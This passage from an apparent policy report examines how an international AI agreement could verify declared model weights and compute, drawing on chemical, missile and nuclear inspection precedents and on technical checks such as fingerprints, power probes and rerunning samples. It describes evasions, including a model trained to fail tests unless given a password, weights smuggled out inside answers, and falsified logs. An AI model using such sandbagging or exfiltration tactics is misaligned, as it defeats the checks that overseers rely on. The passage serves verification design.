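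Restricting post-training would slow improvements to models that are already public. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier at release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot narrowed the gap by a month by training an existing model further. Whether MIRI's post-training cap would have prevented that improvement depends on how much compute Moonshot used.

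The same cap would not prevent people from removing a model's safeguards. The House chairmen estimated that removing them from GLM-5.3 takes a few thousand dollars of computing. At the rental price assumed above, $3,000 buys 1,200 H100-hours, or about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP at the usual training speed. That is about a sixth of the threshold at which MIRI's draft starts to require a report.

### A line that rises with public models

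The parties could also let the limit rise whenever a better open model appears. The American export rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, worked this way. According to the National Law Review, it did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a company trained an open model further, the rule controlled the result only if the extra operations exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could have added up to 10^26 without a licence, a thousand times MIRI's cap.

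A floating limit, which rises with openly released models, never bans a private model weaker than one anybody can download. However, a single developer can then raise the limit for everyone. If the limit is based on training compute, a company could legalise much better private models by publishing a mediocre one trained with an enormous amount of compute. A limit based on tested capability is harder to abuse, because the company would have to release a model with that capability. A government with two strong models could still publish the weaker one to bring the limit closer to the stronger one.

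If public models trail closed ones by 93 days, a floating limit would ban most new closed models for about three months. Requiring developers to delete them would be pointless, since the models would become legal before it made sense to train them again. Joint custody fits better because a developer could place a new model under guard and take it back once public models had caught up, and inspectors could test it in the meantime.

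## Declaring stockpiles: chemical and nuclear precedents for declaring models

Whether the parties agree to guard their over-threshold models jointly, freeze them or delete them in stages, each has to know which models the others have. Arms control treaties usually require every party to list what it holds and let the others check the list. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that the listed items are what the party says they are, but finding out whether it left anything off is much harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls the first question correctness and the second completeness.

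### How chemical and missile declarations work

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a new party 30 days to declare its weapons to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which conducts inspections. The party reports the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of every store and a site diagram that shows the bunkers. For each kind of munition, it reports the calibre, the number of items and the weight of chemical in each. The OPCW's *Article III* also requires a party to say whether it has transferred or received chemical weapons, or had a factory for them, at any time since January 1, 1946. The party may leave out weapons that have been buried on its territory since before 1977.

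Once a party has declared a store, nothing may leave it except to be destroyed. Under the verification annex published by the OPCW, inspectors count the stock, seal the store while they count, and can tag any shell to show whether anyone has tried to remove the shell. They return on unpredictable dates, with 48 hours' notice. When destruction begins, the party notifies them at least four hours before each shipment leaves the store, and they follow the weapons from arrival at the destruction site until the metal parts are mutilated.

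The annex required each party to destroy 1 per cent of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten. The largest holders took much longer. The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes and Russia about 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States on July 7, 2023, 26 years after the Convention took effect. The OPCW (2023) announced that inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes that members had declared.

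That is an excellent record on the correctness of the declarations, but it is not evidence about undeclared weapons. The next day AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) reported that four members (Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria) were suspected of having undeclared stockpiles.

Missile treaties added a way to keep a list current. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia gave each other a full list of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers every six months, base by base. Between lists, they notified each other, usually within five days, when a missile moved, changed status or left service. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, normally its serial number, which inspectors could read on site. START I, the earlier treaty, had required identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged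 more than 25,000 notifications under New START and carried out 328 inspections.

These lists let a few inspectors check a large arsenal. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to examine. If a party had understated the warheads on one missile in ten, a random pick would have had a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. Ten visits, the most the treaty allowed each year, would have raised the chance to 65 per cent. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

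### Nuclear accounting

Inspectors can count missiles, but much of the world's uranium and plutonium is in powders, liquids and gases that they have to weigh and sample. A state that accepts full IAEA inspection sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. After that, each plant keeps accounts much as a warehouse does, and inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

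MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the measured stock at the end. A store that began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 15 should end with 105. If inspectors measure only 104.5, half a kilogram is missing or the measurements are slightly off.

The IAEA judges whether a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). At a big plant, ordinary measurement error can be larger than this. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms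 of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as accounts.

### Four attempts to check completeness

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after years of making highly enriched uranium in a plant that no inspector had visited. The IAEA had to judge whether the country's initial report covered everything the plant had ever produced. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team compared the declared uranium with the plant's accounts, its feed and product registers and its electricity consumption since 1980. Enrichment uses a lot of power, so the electricity records put an upper limit on how much the plant could have made. The uranium-235 balance showed an apparent discrepancy, possibly because the managers had measured the enriched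 uranium carefully but the depleted uranium, which was worth little, only roughly. The team found no evidence that the report was incomplete.

Six months later, in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The declaration had nevertheless been accurate about the uranium. Technicians had melted down the cores and returned the metal to the state's atomic energy corporation by September 6, 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, so the list included it as ordinary enriched uranium. In 1992 the team had visited Vastrap, the desert site where South Africa dug two test shafts in the 1970s. It reported a building the air force used for storage and no evidence of nuclear testing, which was true because nobody had exploded a device there.

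The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports 22 inspection missions, more than 150 inspections and a review of many thousands of operating records. The discrepancy shrank substantially, and the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. This took an unusually helpful government and some luck, since the agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s.

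North Korea's initial report, in May 1992, declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium from one operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the laboratory. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified it. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding more waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors had shown that the report was wrong but could not tell how much plutonium North Korea had left out. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

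The case changed the IAEA's methods, as did the discovery after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme. "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go," an agency veteran recalled of that period in a discussion transcribed by PNNL, an American government laboratory.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients in 2013, and all of it had left the country by mid-2014. Samples from a military research site then contained traces linked to the nerve agents sarin and VX that Syria's declaration did not account for. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint panel of the United Nations and the OPCW held the government responsible. By 2024 the OPCW's team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, the agency came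 to suspect that more than 100 sites might be connected with chemical weapons, far more than Assad had declared.

A list can also be wrong when nobody is lying. In July 2014 scientists clearing out a cold-storage room near Washington found six vials labelled as smallpox, which probably dated from the 1950s. At least two contained live virus. For about thirty years, governments had believed that only the official laboratories in the United States and Russia still had the virus. The room was in a laboratory that had passed from one federal agency to another in 1972, and the vials had been left there.

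Luck and insiders helped in some of these cases, but in every systematic check, inspectors compared a list with evidence that the party could not easily alter, such as electricity records, isotopes in waste or residues on a laboratory wall. The smallpox vials had left no such evidence, so someone had to open the box to find them.

### Why copying defeats the balance

Suppose a company starts the year with five stored copies of the hypothetical model, makes two more, deletes one and has six at the end. Its accounts balance: (5 + 2 − 1) − 6 = 0. If an engineer also copied the file and took it home, even a hundred times, the result would still be zero, because the company would still have its six copies. The formula can detect plutonium theft because taking the metal reduces the amount left in the stockpile.

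The concept of a significant quantity does not help either, because one copy of a model is enough. Smallpox is a closer precedent, since a laboratory can grow any amount of virus from a single vial. The rules for smallpox therefore restrict who may hold any of the virus, and inspectors do not try to account for the amount.

Training, unlike copying, leaves evidence because it occupies many chips for weeks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI agreements would be no worse than those that states managed with nuclear weapons. This conclusion concerns AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips.

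Inspectors could therefore try to account for computation instead of copies. A company with 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If its records account for 95 per cent of that, the unexplained 5 per cent is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little to train the hypothetical model but enough for sixty runs at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The method has the same weakness as plutonium accounting at a large plant, and is useful only when the threshold is high compared with the errors in the accounts.

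For models that a party trained before the agreement, the balance would depend on old records, as it did in South Africa. Job logs, cloud invoices and electricity bills would show roughly which large training runs took place. Companies routinely delete such records, so governments would have to order their preservation when talks begin. A stolen model would not appear in the thief's records.

### A model declaration, field by field

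A declaration is most useful when an inspector can test each entry. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how broad goals for AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a registry that would hold each model's fingerprint, creator, test results and total training compute, including the compute used to train any earlier models it was made from. Under a possession limit, declarations also need to record where the weights are and who is responsible for them. The table shows what a party might enter for the hypothetical model.

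| Field | Example entry | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A 32-byte code for each stored file | The file |
| Size | One trillion weights, one terabyte | The file's length and layout |
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP, parent models included | Job logs, chip purchases, electricity bills |
| Test results | Score beside reference model R, with token budget and date | A new test |
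| Custodian | The company and a responsible officer | Contracts, interviews |
| Sites | Three data centres, by building | Visits |
| Authorised copies | Five stored copies, each numbered | Storage and access logs |
| Derivatives | Forty fine-tuned versions, with the training added to each | Comparison with the parent's weights |

The fingerprint matches only one exact file, so a party needs a separate one for each format in which it stores the model. It could also split each file into four-megabyte pieces and fingerprint each one. The hypothetical model would need 250,000 of these fingerprints, which would take up only eight megabytes in total. Investigators could then identify a fragment of the model, such as ten gigabytes that a network monitor detected leaving a data centre, as long as the thief had not encrypted it.

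A serial number identifies a single missile, but a serial number inside a model file is copied along with the model. A developer can partly solve this by changing a few thousand unimportant weights slightly differently in each authorised copy, which gives each copy its own fingerprint. A leaked copy can then be traced to the place it came from. A careful thief could remove the fingerprint by rounding the weights or by comparing two copies, though most thieves would have only one copy.

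The count of copies should include stored files but not copies in use. At sixteen chips per copy, a service with 100,000 chips could have up to 6,250 copies of the hypothetical model in memory at once, and the number would change from minute to minute. Instead of counting these copies, the party could declare which sites may load the model.

Declarations of derivatives need to be simplified in a similar way. A developer that saved its work every six hours would end the hypothetical model's training with about 460 partly trained versions, each a terabyte in size. It could declare them as one family, with a single entry for the parent and a list of the versions' fingerprints. That entry would also cover small fine-tuned versions, but any version with more than an agreed amount of further training would need its own.

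The entry for custodians should name past custodians as well as current ones. When a state declares a factory for chemical weapons, the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* requires the names of all owners and operators since 1946. AI companies merge, fail and sell their assets, and a forgotten backup in a bankrupt firm's storage account is the likeliest equivalent of the smallpox vials. A party should also list everyone to whom it has ever sent the weights. It may resist, as South Africa did when it refused to identify the countries that had sold it uranium.

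Between full lists, parties could send New START-style notifications when they finish an over-threshold model, move one to a new site or delete one. Notices of training would make these declarations easier to check. A War on the Rocks article considers a demanding case in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. If an agreement required both advance notice of training and declarations of models, inspectors would expect each finished run to produce an entry in the next list, and could ask about any that didn't.

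Parties will certainly make some honest mistakes, so the agreement would need a way to correct them. For example, parties could amend their lists without penalty during the first six months, and after that report forgotten copies within seven days, the same deadline that applies to unwitting holders. The Convention's treatment of buried weapons suggests another allowance. A party could leave out encrypted backups whose keys it had destroyed, provided it declared the model if anyone recovered the key.

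### Which false statements would come to light

Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and country A submits a list with seven false statements or omissions.

| What A does | Evidence against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a trillion-weight model that took 10^26 | The size of the file | Exposed |
| Enters a weaker model's file under the name of its best commercial model | Answers from the public service | Exposed while the service runs |
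| Trains a model to fail tests unless the user types a password | Further training by inspectors | Uncertain |
| Omits a model that it trained secretly with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | A gap in the computing accounts | Uncertain |
| Denies that a small model learned from a larger one's answers | The training data | Probably not exposed |
| Omits a spare copy of a declared model | None | Not exposed |
| Omits a model that it stole from country B | B's declaration, if the copy turns up | Exposed only by luck |

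An inspector could catch the first falsehood with a desk calculation. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 5 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a trillion weights on about 830 billion fragments of text. That is less than one fragment per weight, and developers normally use twenty or more. To catch the second, inspectors could send the same questions to the declared file and to the public service and compare the answers. Harack and colleagues note that rerunning a model with the same random seed should in principle reproduce its output exactly, though this takes some engineering.

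An ability hidden behind a password is harder to deal with. Harack and colleagues warn that further training might not bring out a well-hidden ability, because there might be no trace of it to strengthen. Test results are therefore the least reliable entry in the declaration.

The secret training run would have occupied 25,000 chips for about 35 days. A gap that long is hard to miss, but A could fill it with invented records of failed experiments or customers' work. It would also need its staff to stay silent. A formal declaration helps because anyone who worked on the omitted model knows that their government has signed a specific false statement, and can disprove it with one file. Harack and colleagues describe a similar pressure on regulators. A national agency that has publicly approved an algorithm also loses credibility if international inspectors later question it.

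An undeclared spare copy of a model would matter little until parties had to delete their models by a deadline. Declarations are therefore more trustworthy under an agreement that lets parties keep their models than under one that makes them give the models up.

If the stolen model turned up, the declarations would help prove the theft, though they would not help inspectors find the model. If a defector brought out the file, its fingerprint would match the one B had declared months or years before, and A could not plausibly claim to have made the model first. If A had changed a few weights so that the fingerprints no longer matched, inspectors would have to compare the two files directly.

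### What a declaration might reveal to thieves

A declaration that lets inspectors find a model would also help a thief find it. The sites show where to break in, and the custodian's name shows whom to bribe or threaten. The test results show which model is most worth stealing, and the size shows how long copying it will take and how many chips are needed to run it. Even a published fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the weights, could help a criminal selling a stolen model prove to buyers that the file was genuine.

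Spies would try to steal the lists of declared models. In April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. A new AI inspectorate would know the location of every model over the threshold and would probably have worse security than the companies it inspected.

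New START is a partial precedent for keeping some declared details confidential. The two governments exchanged detailed lists, but Russia released only totals to the public. Under an agreement on models, each party could publish only the number of models it holds and give inspectors each model's size, test results and a broad range for its training compute, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because developers regard the exact figure as a commercial secret.

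Parties could seal the most sensitive entries, the sites and custodians. A party would write them in a file, add a long random number, and submit only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The random number stops anyone from testing likely addresses against the fingerprint. If another party later demanded an inspection, the first would have to produce the file, and the fingerprint would reveal any change since the declaration. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for algorithms, whose owners would register a fingerprint immediately and publish the code years later.

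The same method would stop criminals from authenticating stolen weights if parties also added a secret number to each model's fingerprint. But a foreign government that found a suspicious file could then no longer identify it alone. It would have to ask the owner or the inspectorate to check it against the fingerprints, which would reveal that it had the file.

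## Checking what a state holds and what it runs

Inspectors checking a party's declaration would want to verify which model files it holds and which models its chips run. Running a model uses chips, and each chip can do only a limited number of operations a second. If the declared work accounts for all of the chips' capacity, they could not have run anything else. Inspectors cannot check for stored files this way, because storing a file needs no chips and almost no electricity.

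Inspectors can search the drives at a declared site, and if a piece of a file matches a declared fingerprint, they have proved that a copy is there. A search can't prove that no copy exists, because one could be on another drive or in a form the inspectors can't recognise. Computer scientists have also designed proofs of secure erasure, in which a device gives a distant verifier evidence that it has wiped its memory. Most earlier versions assumed that nobody could help the device during the exchange, but *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol that requires only that any outside helper communicate relatively slowly. Even a perfect proof covers only one device, so a holder who had already copied the file to another drive would still have the model.

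### How many chips a running model needs

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a cluster can stay unmonitored only if it has no more computing speed than sixteen H100s and no more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. They included the memory limit to hinder hidden training, but it also matters for running models, because chips need a model's weights in their own fast memory to use them.

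The hypothetical trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte per weight. One copy fits in an unmonitored cluster and leaves 780 gigabytes for the data that chips keep about each conversation. Two copies would leave 280 gigabytes, and three would not fit. A thousand copies would fill the memory of 6,250 H100s.

However, operators use a single copy of the weights on a server to handle many conversations at once, so the number of chips depends on how many instances run and how fast. An instance is one stream of work, such as one conversation or one AI agent's task.

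In early 2025, DeepSeek published statistics for one day of its service. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each stream. The company used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is roughly 1,070 tokens per second per chip, so about 1,800 chips ran some 90,000 instances at once.

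Benchmark speeds are two to three times higher. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip H100 server, or about 2,800 per chip. vLLM, a project that develops software for running models, reports 2,200 per H200, the H100's successor.

DeepSeek's model uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the hypothetical model uses 27 times as many. The table assumes that the number of chips rises in the same proportion and that each instance produces 20 tokens per second. The lower figures come from the LMSYS benchmark and the higher ones from DeepSeek's own service.

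| Model | H100s for 1,000 instances | H100s for 100,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model of early 2025 | 10 to 20 | 700 to 1,900 |
| The hypothetical model | 200 to 500 | 20,000 to 50,000 |

Sixteen unmonitored H100s could therefore run between 30 and 80 instances of the hypothetical model. Running a thousand would take a cluster that MIRI's draft requires its owner to declare. The draft gives much less assurance about models that use few of their weights at a time. A thousand instances of DeepSeek's model would need about as many chips as the draft lets a party leave unmonitored, and many large models now have a similar design.

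Speed also changes the result. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks chips, describes a trade-off between how fast each user gets an answer and how much text the system produces in total. Agents that work at 100 tokens per second would need at least five times as many chips per instance as the table shows.

An instance is also not equivalent to a human worker. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the tokens a company's models process in a day with the tokens a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. They found that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on a narrow set of tasks. A state with 100,000 instances would have a small fraction of a leading company's capacity, but it could use all its instances on one problem.

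### Declaring and recording the work

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and can ask the operator to account for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates this from the search for hidden sites. Inspectors at a declared site have to establish that the operator described the work accurately, that the models involved have the properties the rules require, and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for operations that use thousands of chips for months.

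The operator would declare its workloads, listing for each block of time the chips in use, the fingerprint of the model they ran and the software version. To repeat any of the work later, inspectors would also need the random seeds and a record of which requests the chips processed together.

An operator could write a false log afterwards, so inspectors need evidence from the time of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The devices compute a fingerprint of all traffic in and out and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Months later, inspectors can pick a fingerprint at random and demand the data it was computed from. If the operator had changed the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

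Random sampling lets inspectors check only a small share of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors challenge k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 challenges, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a site with a billion conversations needs no more challenges than one with a million.

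Sampling is much less likely to catch rare violations. If only one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 challenges would find a false record about 0.3 per cent of the time. That is tolerable for a limit on large-scale running, but much less reassuring if the worry is one dangerous task among a billion harmless ones.

### Matching a running model to its declared fingerprint

Inspectors who know a declared model's fingerprint must still check that the weights in the chips' memory match it. One approach uses security features inside the processors. When a server starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's public records can check the signature remotely.

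*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to extend this to a model whose owner wants to keep the weights secret. The inspectors read the server program's public source code, and the hardware confirms that the server runs exactly that program. The program computes a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the signed evidence. Inspectors can trust the fingerprint without seeing the weights because they trust the code that produced it. An auditor can also attach test results to the fingerprint, so a signed report could confirm that the running model passed the capability tests.

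Until recently this did not work for large models, which need many chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treated that as the main limitation in April 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes Nvidia systems that also encrypt the links between chips, so that an outsider can verify the whole group. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a small slowdown, under 7 per cent for a model with eight billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

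The same survey explains why this isn't enough for a treaty. Chip designers have kept costs low partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. That suits a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company not to physically probe its own machines. Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the building and the machines, and may have a national laboratory to help it attack them.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a rule that chips may run only models on an approved list. He expects it to be difficult to get chips to prove which model they are running, because both the hardware and the software are proprietary. The closest precedent he finds is copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record.

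Inspectors can also identify a model from its answers. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints based on a model's weights or internal activity from those based only on its answers to questions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tests an extreme version of the second kind, which asks for single-token answers and compares how often a model gives each one. Across 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many developers' models, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that it wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. A shorter test of about a hundred questions had an error rate below 11 per cent.

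The study also found that a flagship service under a proprietary brand gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family, the kind of mislabelling an inspector would want to catch. But at a false-positive rate of 7.3 per cent, checking 1,000 honest services would wrongly flag about 73, so the method is better for choosing where to look than for proving a breach. It also works only on services the inspector can query, which rules out secret military systems.

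### Rerunning samples

A stronger test is to repeat some of the computation, and *DiFR* (2025) describes how. The operator declares the weights, the numerical precision, the settings that control how the model picks each token, and the random seed. The inspectors take a sample of questions and answers, run the declared model on them, and check whether it would have produced the same tokens.

Exact agreement is hard to get because chips' rounding varies slightly with the order in which they add numbers. *DiFR* uses statistics to judge whether the differences are small enough to be rounding noise or point to other weights or settings. Developers are also reducing the noise. Cankaya and colleagues cite work that gets bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. In 2026 DeepSeek released software that removes the dependence on grouping, reportedly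 with little loss of speed.

Recomputing 3,200 answers of a thousand tokens each with the hypothetical model takes only about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about 17 minutes at the usual training speed. But the inspectors need chips that both sides trust, and the operator has to bring its weights to those chips.

Rerunning also makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Someone inside a data centre could try to smuggle them out disguised as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a separate, secure server that recomputes answers and flags those the model was unlikely to give. For a model with 30 billion weights, the check limited smuggling to less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' information capacity, with one false alarm in 10,000. At a site that sends out a terabyte a day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model this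 way would take more than 200 days instead of about one, though the delay would be shorter at sites with more traffic.

### Measuring from outside the chip

Physical measurements need less cooperation from the operator. Training with present methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables to permit running models but not training them. Baker and colleagues also consider devices that intercept the data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work.

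Researchers have tested power more than any other measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier could distinguish training, running and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. It could recognise training mostly by the step in which the chip updates the weights, which doesn't happen when a model is only being run. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't falsify its readings in software, but someone has to install and guard it.

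Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method. He recorded the current while a chip did its declared work and flagged anything that looked different, without giving the detector any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained disguised training. Over a full test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The weak point is the reference recording. If it is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training, so inspectors would have to control the recording session closely.

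These are impressive results for one chip running small models. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine signals from many chips before acting. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as the hypothetical model.

Researchers have begun to study the power use of whole datacentres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) calculates how training would appear on a facility's electricity meter. Training repeats the same steps at a steady rate, which adds a regular pulse to the power draw that running models does not. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the amount of computation rather than the type, and derives an upper bound on how much could be hidden given a power record. This bound is well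 suited to checking a limit on running models, because a party that declares 10,000 instances should not be using enough electricity for 100,000.

All of this helps more with a training limit than with a possession limit. Neither of the two experiments tested whether a probe can distinguish one running model from another. If a state declared that it was running an old, permitted model but ran a stolen one of similar design, the power record might look much the same. To detect the switch, inspectors would have to rely on the signed fingerprints or on rerunning samples.

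### Why use is harder to check than training

Scher and colleagues wrote that it is "much easier" to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing AI is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. This is because training and running a model make different demands on the hardware, which an instrument outside the chip can detect. But a running model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is helping to design a better training algorithm or helping a student with homework, and only the text differs.

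Scher discusses using classifiers to screen every prompt and answer for forbidden research. Many companies already screen their services for other forbidden uses, and he expects that adding AI research to the list would be a small step. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests chips that work only when a signed message confirms that an approved classifier has checked the inputs and outputs. In June 2025, it estimated that this was one to four years away.

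MIRI's team did not claim to know how hard it would be to monitor use. They thought it would get harder and more expensive as models improved, and might become impossible.

A limit on which models a party may run is easier to check than a limit on what it does with them, because inspectors would need to know only which weights the chips had loaded, without reading any conversations. If an agreement bans a model outright, the model's fingerprint is enough to identify an exact copy on a declared chip, but if it forbids only some uses, somebody has to monitor the content. Checking which model is running would still require far more access than checking a training limit, because a permitted model and a forbidden one can look alike from outside the chip.

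### Secrecy and readiness

Each check gives a rival government a reason to get close to valuable secrets, so the designs try to limit what inspectors can learn. In the scheme by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors receive only fingerprints, and a passive splitter on the cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a processor built by the other. When inspectors challenge a record, the data goes to a separate secure facility for checking, and the inspectors don't see it directly.

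MIRI's draft allows the technical body to use more automated methods at sensitive facilities and give foreign inspectors less physical access there, partly because militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. This concession may be necessary to get countries to sign, but an intelligence service's own data centre is a likely place to run a stolen foreign model.

Checks could expose ordinary users' secrets too. A classifier that scans every conversation for signs of forbidden research could also detect signs of dissent. Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression. Baker and colleagues suggest checking only very large operations, partly to limit the intrusion, but that would leave a thousand instances of either model in the table unchecked.

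The methods are at very different stages.

| Check | What it can establish | State of the method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprint of loaded weights | Which file a server is running | Nvidia sells the hardware, but it resists physical attack poorly |
| Questions to a public service | Which model is probably answering | Usable now, with errors of 7 to 11 per cent |
| Rerunning samples | Whether the declared model produced an answer | Tested on small models, needs chips that both sides trust |
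| Fingerprints of all traffic | Whether records changed after the event | A design that nobody has built |
| Power probe | Whether a chip is training or running | Tested on one chip at a time |
| Screening of content | What a model is being used for | Routine inside companies, unproven to outsiders |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything that staff know | Ready now, but dependent on people's honesty |

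*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the signed-evidence approach as needing more research before governments could rely on it. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about all checks that rely on chips, network devices or sensors, which they expect operators could evade until engineers make substantial progress. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their traffic device in a few months. Scher and colleagues used an estimate of two to five years for developing on-chip controls that could withstand a covert effort by a capable state. Until then, they would station inspectors at the sites and cut power to any chips whose work nobody could verify.

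### Where the search for undeclared sites fails

The checks described so far apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders can find the rest, and their results depend almost entirely on size.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It removes heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which make it stand out in satellite images because buildings that small rarely have them. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

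A facility with 1,000 H100s usually uses an air-cooled chiller of the kind found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

Electricity records show a similar pattern. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine individually. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100s would draw. The larger count includes only known data centres, and millions of ordinary American businesses are also large enough to use 0.1 megawatts.

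Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. With only four of these in the sample, a classifier that could find half of such sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

The table below sets these results beside the earlier estimates of chips, at about one kilowatt per chip.

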